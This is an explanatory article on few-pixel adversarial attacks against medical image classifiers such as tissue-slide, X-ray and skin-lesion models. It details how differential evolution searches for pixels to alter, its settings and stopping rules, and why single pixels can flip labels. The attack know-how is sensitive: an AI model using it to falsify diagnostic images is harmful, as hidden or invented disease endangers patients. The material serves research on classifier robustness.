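# Few-pixel adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers: how differential evolution finds them and how their success is measured

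## What is a few-pixel attack on a medical image classifier?

A few-pixel attack changes a small, fixed number of pixels in an image so that a classifier assigns the image to the wrong class. On a medical image, this means the classifier labels diseased tissue as healthy or healthy tissue as diseased. An attack that changes only one pixel is called a one-pixel attack. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made the idea well known using everyday photographs. Other groups began trying it on medical images in 2020.

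The classifiers are neural networks, mostly convolutional ones, which pass small filters across an image and combine the results. Training on labelled images sets the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it classifies an image.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel in a colour image holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and each pixel in a grey image holds one. The classifier's only input for a colour tile of 64 by 64 pixels is therefore a list of 12,288 numbers.

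Two of the image types in this literature, tissue slides and skin photographs, are in colour. Tissue slides are thin, stained slices of tissue. A scanner records them through a microscope, and software cuts the very large images into tiles before classifying them. Skin photographs show moles and other pigmented spots, often through a magnifier called a dermatoscope. Chest X-rays, retinal scans by optical coherence tomography (OCT) and breast ultrasound images are grey. Chest X-rays show the lungs and heart as shadows. OCT uses reflected light to show the layers at the back of the eye in cross-section, though some retinal classifiers work on colour photographs instead. Breast ultrasound builds a picture of the tissue from echoes of sound.

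A classifier takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. People often call this score the classifier's confidence, but a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine in ten patients with that score have the disease. How a score becomes a label depends on the task.

In a multi-class task, each image belongs to exactly one class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Classifiers usually calculate these scores with the softmax function, as described in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019). The network computes a raw value for each class, raises e to that value, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all classes. Raw values of 2, 1 and 0 for three kinds of skin lesion give scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores always add up to 1, so raising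 one class's score lowers the combined score of the others by the same amount.

A two-class task needs only one score and a threshold. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) attacks a breast cancer detector that gives each 64-by-64-pixel tissue tile a single score. A score near 1 means that the tile contains mitosis (dividing cells, a sign of how fast a tumour grows), a score near 0 means that it is normal, and the threshold is 0.5. The score describes one tile and does not diagnose the whole slide.

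In a multi-label task, one image can show several diseases, and each disease has its own score and threshold. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) uses a chest X-ray collection with 14 disease labels and counts an image as normal when all 14 scores are below 50%. The scores need not add up to 1, so an attack can raise one disease's score above its threshold without changing the others.

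A flip is a change of label caused by altered pixels. How far the scores must move to cause a flip depends on the rule that turns scores into a label. In the skin example, suppose an attack shifts the scores to 0.46, 0.45 and 0.09. The true class now scores below one half, but the label stays the same because no other class scores higher. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.67 to 0.46 would have flipped the label.

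### Counting pixels or capping the change

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's prediction at will with alterations too faint to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as small but deliberately worst-case. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term "evasion attack" for creating such inputs against a finished model, and requires the altered input to stay similar to the original by some measure of distance.

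Few-pixel attacks differ from most others in how they measure the change to an image. Carlini and Wagner (2016) define both of the relevant measures in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Few-pixel attacks limit the L0 distance, which is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much each one changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Ma and colleagues attacked retinal, X-ray and skin classifiers under an L-infinity limit, so their attacks could change every pixel, but only slightly.

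A grey image might have three pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One attacker may change only one pixel, while another may change every pixel by up to 0.03.

| Altered image | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change (L-infinity) | Within one pixel? | Within 0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, 0.47, 0.83 | 3 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | yes | no |
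| 0.20, 0.50, 0.82 | 1 | 0.02 | yes | yes |

Su and colleagues represent an image of three grey pixels as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each pixel. The L-infinity limit keeps the altered image within a small cube around that point. A one-pixel attack can move the point along any one of three perpendicular lines through it, as far as the scale of grey values allows, and a two-pixel attack can move it anywhere within that scale on the three planes that those lines span. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values differs, so a "one-pixel" change may alter three numbers, and each line becomes a three-dimensional block.

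Together, the lines form a non-convex set, which means that a point halfway between two permitted images may not be permitted. For example, setting only the first pixel to 1.00 is allowed, and so is setting only the third to 0.00, but the average of those two images is 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, which changes two pixels and breaks the limit. Standard L-infinity attacks take many small steps and clip the result back into the cube. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives the non-convex limit and the large size of a single permitted change as reasons why those attacks do not carry over directly.

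An L0 limit also does not restrict how conspicuous each changed pixel can be. Korpihalkola and colleagues found that their search most often settled on pure yellow, and in the caption to one example they point out a bright yellow pixel inside a dark patch of tissue. Su and colleagues present changing only a few pixels as a way to hide the alteration, which may well work in a large, busy photograph. Carlini and Wagner argue that no distance measure like L0 matches human perception perfectly.

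### The attack as an optimisation problem

Su and colleagues state the task in one line. Write x for the original image, e for the change to it, f_adv for the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants, and d for the pixel budget, the largest number of pixels that the attack may change. The attacker then looks for the e that will

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d.

The symbol ‖e‖₀ is the L0 count, and d = 1 gives the one-pixel attack. This is a targeted attack, since it seeks one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, and the usual way to pursue one is to push down the score of the true class:

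minimise f_true(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ d.

The new pixel values must also stay within the range that the image format can store.

For each altered pixel, the attacker chooses a position and a new value. This takes five numbers for a colour pixel (two coordinates and three colour values) and three for a grey one. Tsai and colleagues calculate that there are 841,813,590,016 possible one-pixel changes to a 224 by 224 colour image, such as a skin photograph. A grey image of the same size, such as an X-ray, has only about 12.8 million. Instead of trying every possibility, most studies use differential evolution, a search method that improves a set of candidate pixels by trial and comparison.

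Multi-label tasks need a different objective because the true answer may be several diseases or none. Tsai and colleagues write the true labels as a list, with 1 for each disease present and −1 for each one absent, and rescale the classifier's scores to the same range. They then compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An untargeted attack minimises the similarity to the true list, and a targeted attack maximises the similarity to the attacker's chosen list. Without the rescaling, a healthy image's true labels would all be zero, and their similarity to any list of scores would be zero. However, cosine similarity ignores the magnitude of the lists. If every disease score on a healthy X-ray rose from 0.05 to 0.45, the objective would not change, even though every score would now be just under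 its threshold.

Attacks on medical classifiers also have a direction, since they can either hide a disease or invent one. *One-Pixel Attacks Against Medical Imaging* (Sipola and Kokkonen, 2021) notes that a disease-to-normal flip may delay treatment, while a normal-to-disease flip wastes medical resources. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes they differ, and the direction affects how hard the attack is. One of the collections that Tsai and colleagues attacked has three classes: normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Hiding a disease required a targeted attack to reach the single class "normal", whereas an attack that invented one could produce either disease. Part of any gap in success between the two directions may therefore come from the rules of the task rather than from how healthy and diseased lungs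 look.

### What the attacker sees and controls

In NIST's terms, a typical few-pixel attack requires control of test data and query access. Control of test data means the attacker can alter the image before the classifier receives it. Query access means the attacker can send queries, each a request to the classifier for the scores of one image. The attacker does not change the training data or the network.

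An attack that works from the classifier's scores alone is called a score-based black-box attack. Carlini and Wagner instead assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a score responds to a slight change in each input value. Su and colleagues call their method "semi-black-box", which is fair because the attacker can see from the scores whether a failed attempt came close. With only labels, the search could not rank two candidate pixels that both leave the label unchanged.

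Korpihalkola and colleagues designed their experiment to match these assumptions. They ran the detector in a software container, sent it images over a web interface, and used only the number it returned. This shows that the search needs no inside knowledge of the network. The experiment does not show how an outsider would get write access to a hospital's image files and permission to send the classifier thousands of trial images, and the danger to patients depends heavily on both.

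### From everyday photographs to medical images

The first single-pixel experiments came slightly before the attack that made them famous. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked a pixel at random, changed it strongly and checked whether the label flipped. A few tries were often enough on small images, while on larger ones they changed about 50 random pixels at once. They acknowledged that the new values could fall outside the valid range, so some of the altered images could not exist as ordinary image files. To fix this, they used a more careful search that made weaker changes to more pixels.

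Su and colleagues changed one, three or five pixels in each image, using differential evolution to choose their positions and colours. They posted the work in 2017 and published it in *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* in 2019. Their images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, and from ImageNet, whose larger photographs they resized to 227 by 227. Changing one pixel could change the predicted class of about two thirds of the images in one version of CIFAR-10 and 16% of those from ImageNet.

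The first step towards medical images was *Exploring Adversarial Examples* (Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues, 2018), which reduced a real problem, finding the angle of a surgical instrument in an image, to black-and-white pictures of a single line. The pictures were so simple that the group could flip every pixel of every image in turn, without a search method. They trained 75 small networks, each of which classified all its training images correctly, and for every network they found one-pixel flips that changed its classification. Testing every pixel made the result unusually complete, but it covers only lines on a blank background.

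Work on real medical images followed in 2020, when Paul, Schabath and colleagues attacked a classifier that predicts whether a lung nodule is malignant, in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*. According to *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, their one-pixel attack reduced accuracy by only 2–3%, compared with 36% for a gradient-based attack that could alter the whole image. In December of that year, Korpihalkola and colleagues reported much stronger results on tissue tiles, at least when changing predictions from diseased to normal. In 2023, Tsai and colleagues extended the experiments to skin photographs, chest X-rays and OCT scans, changing up to three pixels in some of the grey images.

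Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, searched the literature from October 2017 to February 2026 and kept 32 studies across all fields. Differential evolution was still the dominant method. Their search terms required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", so the review probably misses work that uses only the terms "sparse" or "L0" attacks. That work has developed separately. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, from November 2026, defines the attacker much as Su and colleagues did, as able to change at most k pixels, each to any value. But the current standard test it describes, sparse-AutoAttack, combines two white-box attacks with one black-box random search. The paper's own experiments again use CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

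## How does differential evolution find the pixels to change?

Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published differential evolution (DE) in 1997, two decades before anyone used it to attack an image classifier. DE minimises a function of several numbers using only the function's values at the points it tries, without needing a gradient. The function can be jagged, noisy or hidden inside someone else's software, so DE suits an attacker who sees only a classifier's scores.

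DE maintains a population of candidate solutions. In each generation, it builds one new candidate for every existing one, using differences between existing candidates to determine the new values. It then compares each new candidate with the old one it might replace and keeps the one with the better fitness, which is a single number. In the simplest untargeted attack, the fitness is the score of the true class, so lower is better.

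### Candidates and the first population

A candidate is a list of numbers that describes one complete alteration. For one colour pixel the list is (x, y, r, g, b), where x is the column and y is the row. For one grey pixel it is (x, y, grey value). Altering more pixels requires a longer list. Tsai and colleagues use six numbers for two grey pixels and nine for three, while *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018) uses 25 for five colour pixels. To test a candidate, the program alters the listed pixels in a copy of the original image and sends the copy to the classifier.

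This encoding avoids the non-convexity of the L0 limit. The midpoint between the candidates (10, 10, 255, 255, 0) and (30, 30, 255, 255, 0) is (20, 20, 255, 255, 0), which is also a single yellow pixel. DE can therefore add and subtract candidates without exceeding the pixel limit. However, the encoding treats position as a quantity, as though a change at column 20 should have roughly the same effect as a change at column 21. Whether that holds depends on the classifier and the image.

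The first population is random, but the distributions it is drawn from vary. In their original one-pixel attack, Su and colleagues drew positions uniformly from the whole image and colour values from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. About a third of these colour values fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips them to the nearest allowed value, they all start at exactly 0 or 255.

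Korpihalkola and colleagues used *differential_evolution*, a routine in SciPy, a free Python library for scientific computing. They started it with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many equal slices as there are candidates and puts one candidate in each slice. With 200 candidates on a 64-by-64 tile, every column and every row gets about three. This covers each variable evenly, but the candidates can touch at most 200 of the tile's 4,096 positions. Even so, the first population sometimes nearly succeeded. In one published example, its best candidate had already lowered a mitosis tile's score from at least 0.9 to almost 0.5.

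### Mutation

To make a new candidate, the basic version of DE picks three different members of the population at random, a, b and c, and computes

a + F(b − c).

The scale factor F controls how much of the difference between b and c gets added to a. Most of the published attacks set it to 0.5. Suppose the three candidates are yellowish pixels in a colour tile:

| | x | y | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
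| a | 30 | 28 | 250 | 240 | 60 |
| b | 34 | 30 | 255 | 255 | 40 |
| c | 20 | 36 | 200 | 180 | 90 |
| b − c | 14 | −6 | 55 | 75 | −50 |
| 0.5(b − c) | 7 | −3 | 27.5 | 37.5 | −25 |
| a + 0.5(b − c) | 37 | 25 | 277.5 | 277.5 | 35 |

Candidate b is 14 columns across and 6 rows back from c, and it is yellower. Adding half of this difference to a gives the new candidate, called the mutant.

Because each step is based on differences between candidates, nobody has to choose a step size for each variable. Two random positions on a 64-pixel-wide tile are on average about 21 columns apart, so early steps with F = 0.5 move a pixel by around 11 columns. If the better candidates gather in one region, the differences between them shrink and so do the steps. The search then shifts automatically from scanning the whole image to making small changes to a pixel's position and shade.

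An ordinary image file cannot store the mutant in the table because its red value is 277.5. Clipping turns the mutant into (37, 25, 255, 255, 35), which is close to pure yellow. In its one-pixel experiments, *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) rounds positions down to whole pixels and clips colours. It also adds the candidate's colour to the original pixel, whereas other programs overwrite the pixel. The library that Korpihalkola and colleagues used replaces an out-of-range number with a random one from the allowed range, so the red value of 277.5 could become 12. Clipping is therefore unlikely to be why their search settled so often on pure yellow.

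Rounding can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, cuts pixel positions down to whole numbers but leaves colours as fractions between 0 and 1. Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds each colour value to the nearest of 256 levels, which could undo a narrowly achieved change in the classifier's prediction. SciPy now lets users restrict a variable to whole numbers, which avoids the problem.

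The mutation formula printed in the 2018 paper has a plus sign between b and c. Code for the attack needs a minus sign there, because DE uses the difference between b and c, as the paper's surrounding text describes. With the plus sign, the example above would give a red value of 477.5.

### Crossover and selection

Some versions of DE use crossover, which mixes the mutant with the candidate it may replace to make a trial candidate for testing. In binomial crossover, the program takes each number in the list from the mutant with a fixed probability, and otherwise from the old candidate. One randomly chosen number always comes from the mutant, so that the trial candidate differs from the old one. With a probability of 0.7, a five-number trial candidate takes an average of 3.8 numbers from the mutant.

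Suppose the old candidate is (12, 50, 90, 90, 200), and the trial takes its column, red and green from the clipped mutant, giving (37, 50, 255, 255, 200). The trial's position, (37, 50), matches neither the old candidate's nor the mutant's, so any information from the search about either position is lost. For their five-pixel attack, Su and colleagues designed a crossover that swaps the two coordinates together and the three colours together, which at least keeps a known position intact.

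The crossover setting is easy to misread because SciPy and the 2018 paper define it in opposite ways. In SciPy, the recombination constant is the probability of taking a number from the mutant, so a value of 1 makes the trial the pure mutant, with no crossover, and a value of 0 changes just one number per trial. In the 2018 paper, a very small value turns crossover off.

SciPy's default strategy has the name "best1bin", which is shorthand for three choices. "Best" means that the mutation starts from the best candidate found so far instead of from a random one, "1" means that it adds one difference, and "bin" means binomial crossover. The mutation becomes

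best + F(b − c).

All the mutants then land around the current best candidate, at distances that depend on how spread out the population still is. This speeds up the search if that candidate is in a good place, but otherwise the search uses many of its queries around a mediocre pixel. By default, SciPy also updates the best candidate within a generation, as soon as a better one appears. The original method updates it only between generations, which lets an attacker send a whole generation of images at once.

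Selection compares each trial only with the old candidate in the same place in the population. If the old candidate leaves the true class's probability at 0.95 and the trial leaves it at 0.94, the trial replaces the old candidate, even if a hundred others are already below 0.80. Many evolutionary algorithms instead rank the whole population and keep the top performers, which can soon fill it with near-copies of one solution. One-to-one comparison lets weaker candidates in other parts of the image survive for longer, and they supply the differences used in later mutations.

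Ties are common because two candidates that round to the same pixel produce the same image. Tsai and colleagues keep the old candidate in a tie. Some implementations accept the new one instead, which lets the population drift across regions where the score does not change.

### What the search compares

A search that minimises the true class's score can rank a candidate that leaves the label unchanged above one that flips it. In a three-class task, for example, one candidate might give scores of 0.42 for the true class and 0.50 and 0.08 for the others, which flips the label. Another might give 0.38 for the true class and 0.31 for each of the others, which leaves the label unchanged. The search ranks the second candidate higher because its true-class score is lower. Using the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes as the fitness avoids this problem,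 which does not occur in two-class tasks.

For chest X-rays with several possible diseases, Tsai and colleagues use cosine similarity as the fitness. With l for the list of labels and s for the list of scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1, it is

l · s / max(‖l‖ ‖s‖, δ).

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The tiny constant δ, 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Rescaling turns a score of 0.5 into 0, so the sign of each rescaled score shows which side of a 50% threshold it is on.

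Three diseases are enough to see how it behaves. In this made-up example, the patient has only the first one.

| Scores | Rescaled scores | Similarity to true labels | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 (original) | 0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.1, −0.9, −0.9 | 0.77 | first disease hidden |
| 0.55, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.9 | 0.70 | none |

An untargeted attack minimises the similarity, so it would rank the last candidate above the middle one, although only the middle one changes the diagnosis. Similarity depends on the overall pattern of scores, so minimising it can lead the search away from the threshold that was easiest to cross. A search that stops at the first changed diagnosis is less affected, because it would end as soon as the middle candidate appeared, but it could still favour candidates like the last one for many generations before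 then. The reported successes are still real, but a search with a fitness function based on the thresholds might have found more.

### When the search stops

All the published attacks discussed here cap the number of generations, and most also stop early once they meet a success criterion, which varies between attacks. Su and colleagues stopped a targeted attack on one version of CIFAR-10 when the target class's score passed 90%, and an untargeted attack on ImageNet when the true class's score fell below 5%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the label can change long before the true class's score drops that far. In their successful ImageNet attacks, the new class had an average score of only about 23%, so the search often continued after the label had changed.

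Tsai and colleagues describe their stopping rule in two slightly different ways. In one, an untargeted search ends as soon as a single image's label flips. In the other, more than 1% of the images in the generation must flip, which means at least two out of 100 candidates. Torchattacks checks after each generation only whether the best candidate has flipped the label. In a multi-class task, it can therefore miss a flip already in the population, because the candidate with the lowest true-class score need not be the one that changes the label.

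SciPy has another rule, which has nothing to do with whether the attack has worked. It stops when the fitness values of the population differ too little:

standard deviation ≤ atol + tol × |mean|.

By default atol is 0 and tol is 0.01, so the search ends once the standard deviation of the candidates' scores is no more than 1% of their mean. For example, if a mitosis tile scores 0.96 on average across 200 candidates, the search ends once the standard deviation is 0.0096 or less.

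This stopping rule makes sense in ordinary optimisation, because a population that has gathered around a minimum has nearly equal values and would gain little from more generations. In a one-pixel attack, the values can also be nearly equal because the candidates are still scattered across the image and hardly any of them has had an effect. The rule uses only the values, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Many of Korpihalkola and colleagues' searches ended early in this way, right after the first population, which makes their success rates harder to interpret.

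The stopping rule also depends on how the programmer writes the fitness. SciPy only minimises, so an attack meant to raise a score must minimise either minus the score or one minus the score. These are equivalent goals, but the second can stop the search sooner. If a normal tile's scores average 0.05, the search stops when their standard deviation falls to 0.0005 with the first version and 0.0095 with the second. Torchattacks uses the second version for targeted attacks, but it turns the rule off by setting atol to −1, which no standard deviation can fall below.

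### Published settings and the number of queries

Although the methods share the name "differential evolution", their main settings differ. The count in the last column includes the first population and assumes that the program stores old scores instead of computing them again.

| Attack | Candidates | How it makes new ones | Most generations | What stops it earlier | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
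| Su and colleagues, one to five pixels | 400 | random base, F = 0.5, no crossover | 100 | score passes a threshold | 40,400 |
| Su and colleagues, five-pixel study of variants | 400 | random base, F from 0.1 to 0.9, crossover varied | 100 | fitness below 0.007 | 40,400 |
| Korpihalkola and colleagues, one pixel | 200 | best1bin, F = 0.5, recombination 0.7 | 100 | fitness values nearly equal | 20,200 |
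| Tsai and colleagues, one to three pixels | 100 | random base, F = 0.5, no crossover | 100 | one or two flips | 10,100 |
| Torchattacks, default for one colour pixel | 10 | recombination 1 | 10 | best candidate flips | 110 |

The usual query count given for Su and colleagues' attack is 40,000, which is 400 candidates times 100 generations. SciPy users can easily exceed this because the library multiplies "popsize" by the number of variables. With five variables, a popsize of 400 produces 2,000 candidates, and a popsize of 40 produces the 200 that Korpihalkola and colleagues used.

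A search usually takes fewer queries than the limit. Su and colleagues report averages between 12,400 and 20,000 queries per search for the three networks they attacked on CIFAR-10, and 25,600 for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on ImageNet. On that version of CIFAR-10, they ran nine targeted searches per image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any worked. Repeating the full procedure could therefore take up to 360,000 queries per image.

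Korpihalkola and colleagues' searches converged after an average of 44 generations when hiding mitosis and 39 when getting normal tiles classified as mitosis. The second average can only refer to searches that got past the first population, since almost none of the attempts on normal tiles did. At 200 queries a generation, hiding mitosis in one tile took about 9,000 queries, and the whole experiment took roughly 50 million across all the tiles they attacked. A laboratory with its own copy of the detector can run that many, but a hospital that logs requests to its system should notice far fewer.

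Averages also depend on whether they include failures. When *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* repeated the AlexNet experiment with a limit of 40,000 queries, DE changed the predicted class of 15.4% of 1,000 images, close to the original 16%. Successful searches took 3,871 queries on average, and half of them needed fewer than about 800. The average across all searches was 34,420, because nearly every failed search reached the limit. The original figure of 25,600 is probably higher than 3,871 more because of the stopping rule than the search itself, since the original experiment continued until the true class's probability was almost zero.

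According to the same paper, DE is worth using only when testing every possible change would take more queries. If each colour value can only go fully up or fully down, a 224-by-224 image has about 401,000 possible one-pixel changes, and a search allowed more queries than that should test them all. A small tissue tile has far fewer. A 64-by-64 tile has 4,096 positions, and the eight colours with every value at 0 or 255 give 32,768 combinations, which is below Su and colleagues' limit. Trying only pure yellow at every position would take 4,096 queries, less than half the number used by the average search for hiding mitosis. Pure yellow was the colour in 2,214 of those attacks, which an attacker could not have known beforehand but could have learned from the first few tiles.

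### Do the settings matter?

Su and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study, using five-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. They wanted less conspicuous pixels as well as flips, so they minimised

0.25 × true-class score + 0.75 × colour cost.

The colour penalty is the sum of the altered pixels' changes in red, green and blue from their original values, divided by 256. The weights determine how much colour change a given drop in the true class's score can offset. Lowering that score by 0.3 improves the fitness by 0.075, which offsets at most about 26 extra levels of total colour change. The group gave colour a high weight because the search otherwise did little to limit colour changes.

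The tests started from a middle setting and changed one thing at a time. On a small convolutional network, the All Convolutional Network, raising the step-size factor F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate from 70.63% to 72.00%. It also increased the average distortion, the change per colour value in each altered pixel, from 20.32 to 25.71 levels. Small steps therefore distorted the pixels about a fifth less, with a success rate only 1.37 percentage points lower. Nine combinations of crossover settings all gave success rates between 70.86% and 72.29%. With 500 images, the full range of success rates in these tests is about eight images, and repeating a random search might change the result by as much.

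The group then tried two values of F on other networks, with crossover almost off:

| Network | Success, F = 0.1 | Success, F = 0.5 | Distortion, F = 0.1 | Distortion, F = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 71.86% | 72.29% | 20.44 | 24.64 |
| Network in Network | 77.64% | 78.24% | 14.76 | 18.99 |
| VGG16 | 56.49% | 61.28% | 22.98 | 24.62 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 31.87% | 26.69% | 2.36 | 6.19 |

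A smaller F gives lower distortion on all four networks, but the claim that F barely affects success looks weaker here. Success was almost five points higher with the larger F on VGG16, and about five points higher with the smaller F on AlexNet. These gaps could be chance, as the AlexNet test used only 250 images, but the result from the first network is not enough to show that F barely affects success on the others, let alone on medical classifiers.

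Because crossover brought no benefit, the group concluded that a successful pixel needs a specific position and a specific colour together, and that almost no colours work in many positions. The evidence for this is weak. If position and colour were so closely linked, heavy crossover should have made attacks less successful. It did not, as 72.06% of attacks succeeded with both kinds of crossover at their highest setting. Pure yellow also succeeded repeatedly on tissue tiles, which suggests that one colour can work in many positions, at least on those images.

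The early-stopping rule in this study had almost no effect. The search was to end early if any candidate's fitness fell below 0.007, which would require a true-class score under 0.028 even with no colour change. At the distortions reported for the CIFAR-10 networks, the colour-change term in the fitness is by itself several times the 0.007 threshold. As expected, the searches used their full 40,000 queries on average.

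### What differential evolution does not guarantee

DE is not guaranteed to find the best pixel, or even a pixel that flips the label when one exists. According to SciPy's manual, a larger population, a higher F that varies from generation to generation, and less recombination can improve the chances, but they slow the search. Su and colleagues expected more candidates or more generations to raise their success rates. Korpihalkola and colleagues found that a larger initial population helped only in rare cases and slowed the search considerably. Changing F and the recombination constant did not affect their success.

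DE's advantage over random search depends on whether good pixels lie near other good ones. Su and colleagues suspected in 2018 that they do, because small steps from existing candidates led to better ones. *Consensus-based optimization* plotted how the fitness of a one-pixel attack varies and found only weak structure. Where a pixel's effect is a poor guide to its neighbours' effects, the differences between candidates give DE little useful information, and it comes close to trying pixels at random. Morshed and colleagues found DE to be the most common search method in their review, but they took its record as a sign of wide adoption rather than superiority, because the studies differ too much in images, networks and rules to rank it against rival methods.

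The basic attack's fitness function uses only the classifier's scores, so a glaring change that lowers the true class's score to 0.30 ranks above a faint one that lowers it to 0.31. In Su and colleagues' one-pixel attacks, the altered pixel changed by an average of 123 to 158 levels per colour channel, roughly half the full scale. Adding a penalty for colour change, as in the five-pixel study, pushes the search towards fainter changes but does not ensure that a person would miss them.

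A search that stops as soon as the predicted class changes may return a pixel that was barely enough to change it. Another run from a different random start may return a different pixel, or none. A success therefore proves that at least one effective change exists for that image and classifier, but the particular pixel, its colour and the size of the score change depend partly on when the search stopped.

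## Why can one pixel change a classifier's answer?

A change to one pixel passes through many layers of weighted sums in a convolutional network, and each layer can weaken or strengthen it. Whether the label flips depends on how much of the change reaches the output and how close the image already was to getting a different label.

By simple arithmetic, one pixel should rarely be enough to change a classifier's answer. Take a linear classifier that gives equal weight to all 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour tile, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 0.03 in the most harmful direction changes the classifier's output by about 369 times the weight of one number. Shifting one pixel's three numbers across the whole scale changes it by 3 times that weight, which is about 120 times less. A one-pixel attack therefore needs a classifier that is far more sensitive to some pixels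 than to others, or an image that the classifier already nearly misclassified.

### How the change spreads

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the weights and adds the results. Changing one pixel changes every sum that includes it, by the size of the change times the weight on that pixel. A 3-by-3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time covers each interior pixel at nine positions, so nine outputs change. A second such layer can spread the change to a 5-by-5 area, and a third to a 7-by-7 area. Each layer also has many kernels, each producing its own grid of outputs, called a feature map.

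Between these layers, most networks set negative values to zero, which can stop a small change from reaching the next layer. If a sum is −3, raising it by 2 still gives an output of 0, while raising it by 5 gives 2. A large change to a pixel can therefore have effects that a small change to the same pixel would not.

Pooling layers shrink a feature map by summarising small blocks of it. Suppose a block contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack turns the 1 into a 9. Max pooling keeps only the largest value, so its output rises from 4 to 9. With average pooling, the output rises only from 2.5 to 4.5. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) found that networks with average pooling resisted adversarial images better than networks with max pooling at similar accuracy, although less well than its theory predicted. That theory is based on gradients, so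 it applies more to faint changes than to a pixel that turns bright yellow.

One pixel can affect almost every value in the later layers of a deep network. A value's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) gives its width as 427 pixels for the last feature maps of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network whose usual input is only 224 pixels wide. Influence is strongest at the centre of the field and fades outwards, with a measured standard deviation of 62 to 65 pixels, about the full width of a tissue tile.

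### How far the image is from the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of images for which the two leading classes tie. The classifier computes a raw value for each class, which softmax then turns into a score. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures an image's position relative to the boundary by the margin, which is the true class's raw value minus the highest raw value among the other classes. The attack succeeds exactly when the margin falls below zero.

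The skin lesion with raw values of 2, 1 and 0 has a margin of 1. Suppose changing one pixel lowers the first value by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6. The scores become about 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10, and the label changes. The same change to an image with raw values of 6, 1 and 0 only lowers the leading score from 0.991 to 0.974, so a tiny change in score can come from a substantial change in the raw values.

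The same paper uses a simplified model in which each "helpful" pixel lowers the margin by a fixed amount, a. One pixel is enough to change the answer only when a is greater than the original margin, m₀. Real pixels differ in how much they help, but the model separates two factors that a success rate combines, which are how much the available pixels lower the margin and how large the margin was at the start.

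Ma and colleagues suggest that smaller changes may be enough to fool medical classifiers than classifiers of everyday photographs. One reason they give is that the complex textures in some medical images create many regions where the classifier responds strongly to small changes. They put more emphasis on network size. The networks used were built for large photograph collections and may be larger than medical tasks need, which would make them more sensitive to input changes. Their attacks made small changes across the whole image, so the evidence applies to single-pixel attacks only by analogy.

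### Following one pixel through the network

To see what happens between the pixel and the label, Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, introduced propagation maps. They ran the original image and the altered one through a ResNet and subtracted the two sets of feature maps, layer by layer. For layer i, the main version of the map is

PMᵢ = maxₖ (FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖ^adv),

where FMᵢ,ₖ is the feature map from kernel k for the original image, and "adv" marks the altered one. At each position, the map keeps the largest difference across all the kernels. A second version takes the average instead. As printed, the formula counts a fall in a value as positive and a rise as negative, although the paper also describes the differences as absolute.

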